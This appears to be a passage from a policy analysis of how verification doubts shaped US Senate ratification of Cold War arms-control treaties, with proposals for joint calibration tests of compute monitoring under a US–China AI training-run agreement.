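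Negotiators could also cap the number of large aircraft that return to base and require sealed engagement records from each one. These aircraft are the easiest to count and the best suited to glass boxes. Senators would then have some evidence about human control as well as about how many aircraft there are, but the agreement would not cover small one-way drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

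## Do doubts about verification decide whether treaties are ratified?

Limits on things inspectors can count will be easier to approve only if verification affects how senators vote. Legislators may have rejected past treaties because the other side could cheat without being caught, in which case better monitoring would win them over. Or opponents may have disliked the treaties for other reasons and raised verification because nobody can fully dispel doubts about it. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, leaned towards the second explanation in an essay written before negotiators had finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, saying that verification debates are usually "a surrogate for larger political issues".

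If the first explanation is right, treaties that are easy to monitor should win more Senate votes than harder ones. If the second is right, votes should depend on party, relations with the other country and the burden the treaty places on the United States, regardless of how easy it is to monitor. The table lists six cases that help distinguish between the two explanations.

| Case | Disputed technical claim | Outcome | Other explanations |
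|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1963 | Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake | No full ban; Senate approved a partial one 80–19 | Both armed forces wanted to keep testing |
| SALT II, 1979 | The loss of posts in Iran left the US unable to monitor new Soviet missiles | No Senate vote | Defence spending, distrust of Moscow, Afghanistan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Inspectors could miss small-scale production | Approved 74–26 | The US was already destroying its chemical weapons |
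| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Small or muffled tests could escape detection | Rejected 48–51 | Wish to keep the option of testing; party conflict |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | The treaty had no inspections of its own | Approved 95–0 | Republican president, good relations with Russia |
| New START, 2010 | Inspectors could not confirm the warhead limit | Approved 71–26 | Spending on nuclear weapons, party conflict |

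### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, as Daley recounts. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. Inspectors were needed because some underground tests looked like earthquakes on a seismometer. American officials had also worried since 1959 about decoupling, exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its signal. In 1962 the United States had insisted on seismic stations inside the Soviet Union as well as inspections, according to Corden, a former American arms-control official.

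A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose seismometers recorded 20 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union, one of which was a secret test. If inspectors picked events at random and always recognised a test, they would have a 15% chance of finding it with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. Over five years, with one secret test a year, their chance of catching at least one would be 56% with three inspections a year and 88% with seven.

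Seismologists could help estimate such percentages, but they could not say whether 56% was enough. Daley writes that neither side's number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The United States had asked for about 20 inspections a few years earlier, and better seismology explains only part of the drop to seven. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) writes that Soviet officials regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage, and it thinks both governments sincerely held their positions.

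Later in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Each country could monitor compliance with its own equipment, and the Senate approved the treaty 80–19. Doubts about verification had therefore changed the treaty before the Senate voted, by removing the ban on underground tests, which would have required inspectors. But American and Soviet weapons designers also wanted to keep testing, and both countries tested underground for decades. Better seismometers might have led to a full ban, or the two governments might have found another reason to exempt underground tests.

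In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) studied this dispute and later ones. She argues that judging whether a rival is cooperating is a political problem that technology cannot solve. Daley summarises her view of "adequate" verification as follows. The evidence rules out some claims, because instruments have detection limits, cheating has costs and false alarms have measurable rates, and politicians decide how much risk to tolerate within the range that remains. Decoupling, for example, was physically possible, but its usefulness depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be.

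Gallagher found that governments agreed on verification when the important players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought that workable checks would not be too burdensome. She gives two reasons why governments failed to agree. Each superpower wanted to check the other by itself instead of jointly, which increased the temptation to cheat or spy. Players who did not want significant limits also deliberately made the existing difficulties worse. As evidence for the second reason, her history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if it could be verified.

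Gallagher's account is therefore consistent with both explanations, and so is the history of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974 and renegotiated its verification between 1982 and 1990. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude in *The politics of verification* that those talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. Yet the Senate approved the treaty 98–0 once the new procedures were in place, which is what we would expect if the earlier doubts were sincere. The Cold War was also ending by then, so the new procedures may not fully explain the vote.

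### SALT II and the loss of the Iranian posts

SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, limited long-range missiles and bombers. It allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile. To tell a new missile from a modified old one, American analysts relied on the data that Soviet missiles transmitted by radio during test flights. The United States had collected much of this data at listening posts in Iran, which it had just lost in the revolution there.

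Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that after the loss of the posts, it would take about a year to recover enough capability to verify the treaty's limits on new missiles. CIA Director Stansfield Turner reportedly told senators that a full recovery would take until 1984. The estimates were compatible because Brown was describing what the treaty required and Turner was describing everything the posts had provided, so a senator could choose whichever standard supported his vote.

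At least one senator's doubts about verification seem to have been sincere. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat who did not generally oppose arms control, refused to support the treaty until the United States had replaced the lost capability. He voted against it in the Foreign Relations Committee, which approved it 9–6 in November 1979.

The other intelligence dispute, over whether a Soviet brigade in Cuba was a combat unit, began within the government and became public in August 1979. SALT II did not limit Soviet troops in Cuba, so the brigade could not violate it. But the troops had apparently been there since the early 1960s, and people asked what else American intelligence had missed. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whose history of the debate is a main source for Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's *The Ratification Premium*, found that the episode drew attention to verification, weakened confidence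 in Carter and delayed the hearings. He concluded that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August.

Defence spending was also an obstacle. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military affairs, had some concerns about verification but cared more about the defence budget. In July he offered to support the treaty in return for higher spending. He and two colleagues then asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5% a year, when Carter had proposed 3%. Carter resisted for months, then on 12 December announced an increase of about 4%. Five days later 19 senators, including Nunn, wrote to complain that American forces were still falling behind.

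The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the SALT II treaty aside. The invasion changed senators' view of Soviet intentions, though they learned nothing new from it about telemetry or missile counts. Kreps and colleagues think that no amount of defence spending could have won enough votes afterwards. Doubts about monitoring had helped to delay the vote, so the treaty was still unratified when relations collapsed, but those doubts alone did not defeat it. The United States then kept to the treaty's main limits until 1986, although it had never ratified the treaty and its officials accused Moscow of violations.

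### Chemical weapons in 1997, nuclear tests in 1999

The Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty within two and a half years of each other. Both times, Bill Clinton was president, Republicans had the majority, and most of the senators were the same. The test ban was easier to monitor, because a nuclear explosion produces signals that can be detected around the world, whereas a small batch of nerve agent can be made in a plant that looks like any other chemical plant. Yet the test ban did worse, which suggests that ease of monitoring did not decide the votes.

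In 1994 the director of the CIA, James Woolsey, told senators that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention, particularly small ones. The Senate still approved it on 24 April 1997. The vote was 74–26, and the resolution contained 28 conditions (Clinton 1997, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* shows that all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour, a total seven votes higher than the convention needed.

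The conditions mattered to some senators' votes. In a speech archived on the US government's govinfo site, one senator said he would reconsider his support if colleagues removed the conditions that made the convention "effective, enforceable and verifiable". But the Senate also restricted what foreign inspectors could do in the United States. One condition barred them from sending samples taken there to laboratories abroad, and a 1998 law let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Because other countries could claim the same exceptions, these restrictions weakened the inspections that senators wanted to use to catch cheating abroad.

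The United States also gave up little by joining the convention. A 1985 law had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in a letter quoted in the debate that American forces did not need such weapons to deter or respond to an attack. Clinton also made political concessions. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, let the convention reach a vote at about the time Clinton agreed to a reorganisation of the State Department that Helms had long wanted.

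Helms kept the test ban in his committee for two years. In the autumn of 1999, the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, who opposed the treaty, suddenly scheduled a vote, AIP's *Vote Scheduled on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reported. The Senate rejected it on 13 October, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and one senator answering "present", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). The treaty fell 19 votes short of the required two-thirds. Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) noted that only four Republicans voted in favour. The treaty was the first arms-control agreement of the nuclear age to lose a Senate vote, according to Dannheisser's *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (1999).

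The technical dispute was about very small tests. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and it could detect smaller ones in many places. Setting off a device in a suitable cavity, known as decoupling, can reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, so a decoupled one-kiloton test could look like an explosion of 14 tons. Shortly before the vote, the press reported that the CIA doubted it could monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough. Supporters replied that such small tests would be of limited use to a country developing new weapons and that a cheater could not be sure of avoiding detection.

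Opponents also objected to the effect of a ban on the American arsenal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* claimed that the United States could not keep its own nuclear weapons safe and reliable without testing. A senator who believed this would have voted against a ban even if every secret test were certain to be detected. This is the clearest difference from 1997, when the generals said they could do without the weapons the Chemical Weapons Convention banned.

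Party conflict also affected the handling of the treaty. On the final day, the Senate voted 55–45 along party lines to return to the treaty, a motion that Democratic leader Tom Daschle described as a vote to kill it. According to the Congressional Record (1999), Lott had already told the Senate that the test ban would get 15 or 16 hours of debate, more than most recent treaties. Daschle disputed the comparison and complained about the lack of hearings, pointing out that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor. Even some of the test ban's opponents, such as Virginia Republican John Warner, had tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001.

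Partisanship does not explain every vote. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, led support for the chemical convention and later backed New START, but he voted against the test ban. He doubted that the treaty could be verified and enforced, and he also doubted that it was safe for the American stockpile, so even from his vote we cannot tell which doubt was decisive. The dispute over very small tests has continued. Kimball (2025) called for the five main nuclear powers to hold technical talks about them, after President Trump suggested in October 2025 that he would resume American testing "on an equal basis".

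### What presidents pay for ratification

If senators' stated reasons are unreliable, their bargaining may be better evidence of what decides their votes. In a 2018 study, Kreps and colleagues asked why Republican presidents have had an easier time with arms control than Democratic presidents. They built a mathematical model of ratification, then compared two pairs of treaties. In each pair, a Republican signed one treaty and a Democrat signed the other.

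In the model, a politician judges military spending by

U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f),

where m is the share of national resources that the politician's own country spends on its forces and f is the share that its rival spends. The first term is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, weighted by g, which measures how hawkish the politician is. Suppose both countries spend 25%. A politician with g = 1 is then content with 25%. One with g = 1.44 would prefer 35%, and one with g = 0.64 would prefer 15% even if the rival cut nothing.

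A dovish president has a credibility problem. In the model, the president and a few defence specialists in the Senate know whether the rival will keep its promise, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. If a hawkish president proposes cuts, that senator can infer that they are safe, because a hawk would not otherwise want them. A dovish president might want the cuts anyway, so the senator learns nothing from the proposal. The senator therefore seeks the endorsement of a hawkish specialist, who can demand something in return.

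Even when the specialist endorses a treaty in exchange for a concession, the deciding senator can learn from the size of the concession, because the specialist would demand much more to support a treaty that the rival was going to break. Kreps and colleagues call this concession a "ratification premium". They expect it to take the form of military spending that the treaty does not restrict, because a favour unrelated to defence would make the endorsement look corrupt.

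Their first pair of treaties matches this pattern. Under President Nixon, the Senate approved the 1972 agreements, the predecessors of SALT II, by 88–2. Nixon promised a new submarine and a bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" both anyway. Carter had to offer Nunn spending that Carter himself did not want.

The second pair is a better test of whether verification decides votes. President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of an older treaty, START I, which was due to expire in 2009. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it was as "flimsy" a treaty as the Senate had ever considered. Senators voted 50–45 against his attempt to strengthen its verification and then approved the treaty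 95–0.

President Obama's New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit on warheads to 1,550 and added new inspections, but 26 senators voted against it. Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the United States could not reliably verify the limit. He pointed out that the ten yearly inspections able to count warheads on missiles would sample only 2 to 3% of the Russian force. Defense Secretary Robert Gates applied Nitze's standard, replying that Russia could not cheat on a militarily significant scale, partly because enough American forces would survive any attack.

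Both could be right. If Russia had put too many warheads on one in ten of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had a 65% chance of including at least one overloaded missile, and 30 inspections over three years would have had a 96% chance. If it had overloaded one in 50, ten inspections would have had only an 18% chance, but the violation would also have been much smaller.

The treaty with more verification thus met more resistance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring decides votes. But relations with Russia had worsened, especially after its 2008 war with Georgia, so a senator could reasonably have asked for stronger checks in 2010 than in 2003. *Wellen and Ford*, an exchange on arms-control verification, includes the conservative argument for doing this, which is that a country has little need to inspect a partner it trusts but should be very careful with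 one it doesn't.

Obama also promised much more money than Bush. He offered $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons when he submitted the treaty, and in November he raised the total to about $85 billion over ten years. Officials had negotiated at least 30 times with Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican, but he still withdrew his support. Obama kept the offer in place, and Bob Corker of Tennessee endorsed the treaty instead. The Senate approved it on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two-thirds it needed.

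Spending on new weapons can settle real doubts about verification, because the weapons can make undetected cheating less harmful. If the United States could produce warheads faster, it could respond faster to a Russian violation, so discovering the violation late would do less harm. Some senators may have treated the $85 billion as insurance against violations that inspectors would miss, while others wanted the weapons with or without a treaty.

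The model does not distinguish between these groups. It treats the quality of monitoring as one of several factors, along with the rival's intentions, that make a treaty safe or unsafe. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisan and hawkish senators also behave identically in the model. Their cases support the claim that Democratic presidents concede more to get treaties ratified, but do not show how much of those concessions is due to doubts about verification.

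A president who wanted the Senate to approve a compute limit would probably have to make a similar offer, though this is an extrapolation from nuclear weapons. The equivalent of the usual offer would be more computing power for the Pentagon. That might please hawks, but it would undermine a cap that covered military chips, and China could refuse a cap that exempted them. Spending on cyber defence or conventional weapons would cause less trouble. Kreps and colleagues assume that the other country does not react to such offers, and Moscow apparently did not object to the ones Carter and Obama made.

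### One rejection in fourteen votes

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945, including multilateral treaties that both joined. Fourteen reached a vote, and the Senate rejected only the test ban, in 1999. Because there was only one rejection, anything unusual about 1999 could have caused it, including the hurried debate, the technical doubts and Republican hostility to Clinton after his impeachment. Scholars also chose these cases because they were controversial or made good comparisons, so the cases are not a fair sample of all treaties.

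The record of Senate votes probably understates the effect of doubts about verification, because it leaves out treaties and provisions that never reached a vote. A president who expects to lose over verification may not sign a treaty, or may remove the disputed part, as in 1963. On the other hand, the Senate unanimously approved the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. According to the Stimson Center, the Senate also approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty before international inspectors had concluded their agreements. The United States gave up little that it wanted in either case.

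Most of the evidence is American, and other legislatures may have different concerns. RFE/RL (1997) reported that Russia's lower house postponed ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention the day after the US Senate approved it, citing the country's "very difficult economic conditions". The US Senate was the first legislature to reject the test ban, according to the Acronym Institute. At the time of the vote, Russia and China had not ratified it either, and India and Pakistan had not signed it. Chinese doubts about American compliance would be even harder to find in a voting record, because China's leaders settle such questions before the legislature votes.

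Good monitoring does not guarantee approval. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including New START's, but senators had to vote on New START before its inspections began. Baker also notes that AI talks could fail for reasons other than verification, such as partisan obstruction, international tension and technology that changes faster than negotiators can work.

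### How the standard could rise for a compute threshold

In August 2026 Daley argued that AI could make the political problem worse, because each attempt to solve one part of it worsens another. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give, and this leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home cite the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting it requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better AI tools could speed up this cycle, since they would help inspectors both detect cheating and extract secrets from the same data.

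Daley's example is an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began and allow monitoring of it. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was building without preventing either from building it. He assumes that both governments want such warning. If one of them expected a small lead in AI to become permanent, it would have little reason to take part, and better monitoring would not change that.

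Suppose the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and China, worried about exposing military work, offered only power readings from its data centres. An opponent in the Senate could cite Kimpson and colleagues' worst case, in which hidden work exceeded a machine's declared capacity, and supporters would reply that this case was unrealistic. Senators might then require inspectors to re-run parts of the declared work, which, combined with other restrictions, cut the possible hidden work to 5.9%. But inspectors would need access to code, data and model weights, so China might exclude its military sites, and senators would then ask what those sites were doing.

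Even the smaller figure could still be disputed. For a site with 10,000 H100s, 5.9% of peak capacity is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a month, well below the threshold. An opponent could point out that seven such sites could hide a run of 10^25 FLOP between them. A supporter could answer that the sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which network taps might reveal. Both arguments would be technically reasonable, and the Senate would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley expects some of these challenges to expose real defects and others to be attempts to block the agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

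This is a prediction, because no legislature has debated a compute threshold. The historical cases fit it only in part. Senators' restrictions on chemical inspections show that the same people can want more access abroad and less at home. The Reagan administration had also demanded chemical inspections anywhere, without a right of refusal, and the Stimson Center expected the final convention to fall well short of that. But the United States asked for fewer test-ban inspections as the talks went on, and the chemical convention passed with doubts about verification unresolved. Governments can stop the process by deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

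Daley thinks early joint testing could slow it down. American and Chinese specialists would agree on possible ways of cheating, try them against the monitoring equipment and publish how often each one worked, keeping sensitive methods secret. Senators could then ask that any demand for more access be based on a weakness shown in testing. This would help only if both sides trusted the testers. SIPRI warned that states, like people, tend to use evidence to confirm what they already think.

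The physicist David Hafemeister's experience with the ratification of three treaties offers some support for presenting technical issues early. He concluded that doing so greatly reduced their politicisation at the end of the process. He wrote this in a chapter answering the questions he expected senators to ask about the Comprehensive Test Ban. The Senate later voted on that treaty almost entirely along party lines.

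## How disputes over declared forces and tests were settled

Whether technical work can resolve a dispute depends on what the two sides disagree about. The table lists four Cold War disputes, and governments settled three of them.

| Negotiation | Disagreement | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban | How powerful Soviet tests were | Joint measurement and a new protocol | 16 years from signature to entry into force |
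| INF Treaty | What inspectors could open and enter | Written clarifications | About a week's delay in the Senate |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Which units' equipment counted | A binding Soviet statement | Seven months from signature |
| Vienna troop talks | How many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had | Nothing | 15 years without agreement |

### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield (explosive power) above 150 kilotons. American officials planned to check Soviet tests using seismic waves measured outside the Soviet Union. Later administrations decided that this method was too uncertain and suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, so the treaty stayed unratified, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with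 the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990). In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

A difference in geology made Soviet tests look larger than they were, as *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains in a study for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Analysts had worked out how seismic magnitude relates to yield mainly from American tests in Nevada, where unusually hot rock deep underground absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the energy well. An explosion there produced a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher than an equal one in Nevada.

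The relationship has the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield).

The constants the US government used are secret, so this example assumes b = 0.75. An offset of 0.35 then multiplies the apparent yield by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A 100-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would look like a 290-kiloton test, approximately, which is almost twice the limit. A test of just over 51 kilotons would appear to reach the limit.

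American analysts knew about this bias and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes. Over about a decade, panels of seismologists repeatedly told the government that the correction was too small, and officials increased it several times.

Random error caused a separate problem. The government often described its estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. With an error that large, a 200-kiloton test would have about a 21% chance of being measured below 150 kilotons, compared with less than 2% if the factor were 1.3. Permitted tests at exactly 150 kilotons would be measured above the limit about half the time. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 had central estimates above the limit, and analysts who applied the same methods to American tests found about as many. The Office of Technology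 Assessment reported that statistical studies of the whole series pointed to Soviet compliance. The 1987 accusation therefore had weak support, though the data could not exclude small violations.

### The joint experiment and the new protocol

The 1974 treaty did provide for better data, but only after ratification. Each side would then report the geology of its test sites and the yields of two calibration tests in each distinct area. So senators were asked to approve the treaty before they could see data that might have reassured them. MIRI's draft AI treaty has the same problem with its first register of chips. The 1974 treaty also gave neither side a way to check that the other had reported its calibration yields honestly.

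The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled beside the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. Analysts use that speed and the properties of the rock to calculate the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurement, which does not require foreigners at the test site.

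In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats resolve this disagreement, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They decided to measure the same explosions with both methods. The United States set off the first in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union set off the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, each with the other side's scientists and equipment present. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and had no purpose besides these measurements. An American participant said his side had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before.

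On the day of the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). Analysts had hardly had time to study the results, so this was probably a negotiating position. In May, the Office of Technology Assessment had argued that CORRTEX could calibrate the Soviet site with one or two tests, after which seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. On that view, the United States did not need foreign equipment at every large test. Gregory van der Vink, who directed the study, later co-wrote the article on the misuse of technical arguments in these talks that is quoted in the previous section, so the two sources are not independent.

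In November 1987 the American negotiator said that if Moscow accepted CORRTEX, the government could send amended treaties to the Senate within six months (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Presidents Bush and Gorbachev did not sign the new protocol until 1 June 1990. It allowed both methods for tests above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for tests above 35 kilotons.

These trigger levels were set far below the limit to make cheating harder. Inspectors at a test site would notice a large cavity or porous material meant to muffle an explosion. To keep them away, a cheat would have to make an illegal test look smaller than 35 kilotons, which is much harder than making it look smaller than 150. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described how the Soviet Union might hide a 300-kiloton test in this way. The Soviets would need to dig a huge cavity, which would take years and cost hundreds of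 millions of dollars, and American intelligence might still find it.

The committee also asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff how large a violation would matter militarily, and asked the Secretary of Energy what the Soviet Union would need to carry one out. Intelligence agencies then assessed whether they would detect such an effort. Nitze's standard raises these same questions. The committee concluded that the Soviet Union could slightly exceed the limit without the United States being certain, but that exceeding it by much would take a long, costly and risky effort. It also ruled out any major violation in the past. After the Senate's unanimous vote, the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association.

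The joint experiment was one of several reasons for this success. Estimates of Soviet yields had been falling anyway as Americans learned more about the geology, and relations between the two countries were much better in 1990 than in 1983. But the experiment gave both governments data from the disputed sites before ratification, which the original treaty would not have done.

### Inspectors' rights under the INF Treaty

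The INF Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Negotiators had left out many practical details. In the spring of 1988, delegations met in Moscow, Washington and Vienna and resolved more than a hundred of them, including how to refuel inspectors' aircraft and whether inspectors could carry flashlights, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint U.S./Soviet Technical Talks*, part of an official history.

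Some disagreements were more serious, because Soviet officers read the inspection rules more narrowly than American officials did. The two sides disputed whether inspectors could look inside containers big enough for a single missile stage, and how much access they would have to certain plants. Senators also wanted to know whether the treaty covered missiles that used "futuristic" technology instead of nuclear warheads. The majority leader, Robert Byrd, postponed the Senate debate, which had been planned to start on 9 May. Reagan's chief of staff and national security adviser agreed to the delay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Pact Debate Put Off in Jolt to Summit Hopes*.

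The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets say verification issues are no problem* reported a Soviet military commentator's prediction that the two sides would settle these points "quite quickly", and they did. Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze met in Geneva that week and announced an agreement on 12 May. An exchange of diplomatic notes clarified nine issues and became part of the official treaty documents. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Settle All INF Snags* reported a senior Pentagon official's statement that every outcome matched the original American reading. On 26 May the Senate voted 96–0 to incorporate the clarifications, and the next day it approved the treaty.

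The dispute was settled quickly partly because both leaders had a deadline. Reagan was due to meet Gorbachev in Moscow on 29 May and wanted to exchange ratification documents there. It also helped that the dispute was about what the treaty permitted, so two ministers could end it by agreeing on the meaning in writing, without measuring anything. If one side had been using the narrow reading to hide missiles, its minister would have had more reason to refuse.

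### Soviet tanks in naval units

On 19 November 1990, 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment. The Soviet Union had moved some army equipment to naval infantry and coastal defence units, and argued that Article III exempted those units from the limits. The other signatories disagreed. In March 1991, the Soviet foreign minister asked US Secretary of State James Baker to reconsider. Baker replied that "only one has changed the rules", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!*. President Bush then wrote to Gorbachev.

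The two governments never agreed on what Article III meant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official American document, says that the only workable solution was to let each side keep its interpretation. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), issued on 14 June, capped the disputed equipment instead. Coastal defence forces could have no more than 813 tanks and naval infantry no more than 120. All other land-based equipment in the treaty's categories would count, whatever unit it belonged to, unless the treaty or the statement specified otherwise. The statement was legally binding and would last as long as the treaty.

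Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July, less than four weeks later. The statement removed the practical advantage of moving more tanks into naval units, so senators could consider the treaty without deciding who had been right. The treaty's difficulties continued, however, and the Soviet Union collapsed that December. The Federation of American Scientists counts four extraordinary conferences in 1991 and 1992 at which the signatories dealt with the effects of Soviet turmoil, including how to divide the treaty's obligations among the successor states.

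### Troop numbers in Vienna

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 on cutting their troops in Central Europe, but these earlier talks failed. The two sides eventually accepted a ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops each. In 1976 the Pact declared that it had about 805,000, but NATO estimated roughly 150,000 more. To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own count, or about 255,000 by NATO's.

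Some of the gap may have come from different rules about whom to count, since soldiers in one alliance did jobs that civilians did in the other. Exchanging more figures did not close the gap. Satellite images could show tanks and barracks but not the soldiers inside, and there were no inspections to check either number. In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting on agreed figures before the first cuts and proposed small withdrawals, with inspections to check the forces that remained. The Pact rejected the inspections, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

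The dispute over numbers was probably not the only obstacle. NATO governments had entered the talks partly to discourage Congress from withdrawing American troops unilaterally, and the talks served that purpose even without an agreement. Negotiators reached the 1990 treaty after they switched to capping equipment, which inspectors could count at declared sites.

### Which method suits which dispute

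Joint measurement works when the two sides disagree about a physical quantity and can measure it with instruments. The Vienna negotiators also disagreed about a quantity, but they could not measure it because they had no access to each other's bases. Written clarification suits disputes about what a text means and can be very fast. The conventional forces case shows that the parties do not have to agree on the meaning, as long as they accept a rule for what happens next.

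Legislatures can also attach conditions to their consent, which are most useful for problems within their own government. Before the Threshold Test Ban vote, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that the president not exchange ratification documents until he had certified that the United States had enough time and money to prepare, including to protect against Soviet spies posing as inspectors. Another proposed condition would have sent any important change to the inspection rules back to the Senate. Such conditions bind the president, but not the other country unless it accepts them. They can also lead to a separate dispute, as when Reagan doubted that the Senate's conditions on interpreting the INF Treaty were constitutional (Reagan Library, 1988).

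A treaty needs a standing commission to settle disputes that arise after it takes effect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes the one that START I created. Diplomats, military officers and technical experts from both countries met in private several times a year and decided by consensus, and either side could call a special session. Together with ordinary diplomacy, the commission settled the disputes under START I. Its successor under New START worked only while both governments wanted it to. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia had not met for a session since October 2021, and the next month Russia suspended its participation in the treaty over Western support for Ukraine.

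AI negotiators could use all four methods, but the applications below are proposals. The United States and China could do this work through their dialogue, though neither government appears to have announced joint test inspections, trial declarations or a shared technical panel.

### Test inspections at data centres

An AI version of the joint experiment would take place before either country signed a limit. Each government would offer a data centre, and the other's team would bring its power meters, network taps or other equipment. The host would run a training job whose size both sides knew, and the visitors would test how accurately they could measure it.

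The direct cost could be small. Running 1,000 H100s for a day, at the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, would take about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $72,000, a tiny fraction of the price of the Nevada explosion. The main drawback would be the risk of exposing secrets, which the host could limit by choosing a commercial site with no military work. But the test would then not show whether the equipment was safe to use at a military site.

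Inspectors would need to calibrate their estimates to the type of chip, just as estimates of nuclear test yields had to be calibrated to the rock at the test site. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Huawei chips use twice as much energy per operation as Nvidia chips. If inspectors used the Nvidia figure to estimate the size of a training run on Huawei chips, a permitted run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would look like 1.2 × 10^25, which is over a limit of 10^25. American officials could then accuse China of cheating because of a measurement error. A joint test on both kinds of chip would reveal the error beforehand.

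This comparison is limited because an operator can change how much energy a chip uses for each operation, as Kimpson and colleagues found, whereas the Soviet government could not change the rock beneath Kazakhstan. A calibration from one honest run might therefore mislead inspectors about the next run. AI trials would need to include a team that tries to cheat and be repeated for each new generation of chips.

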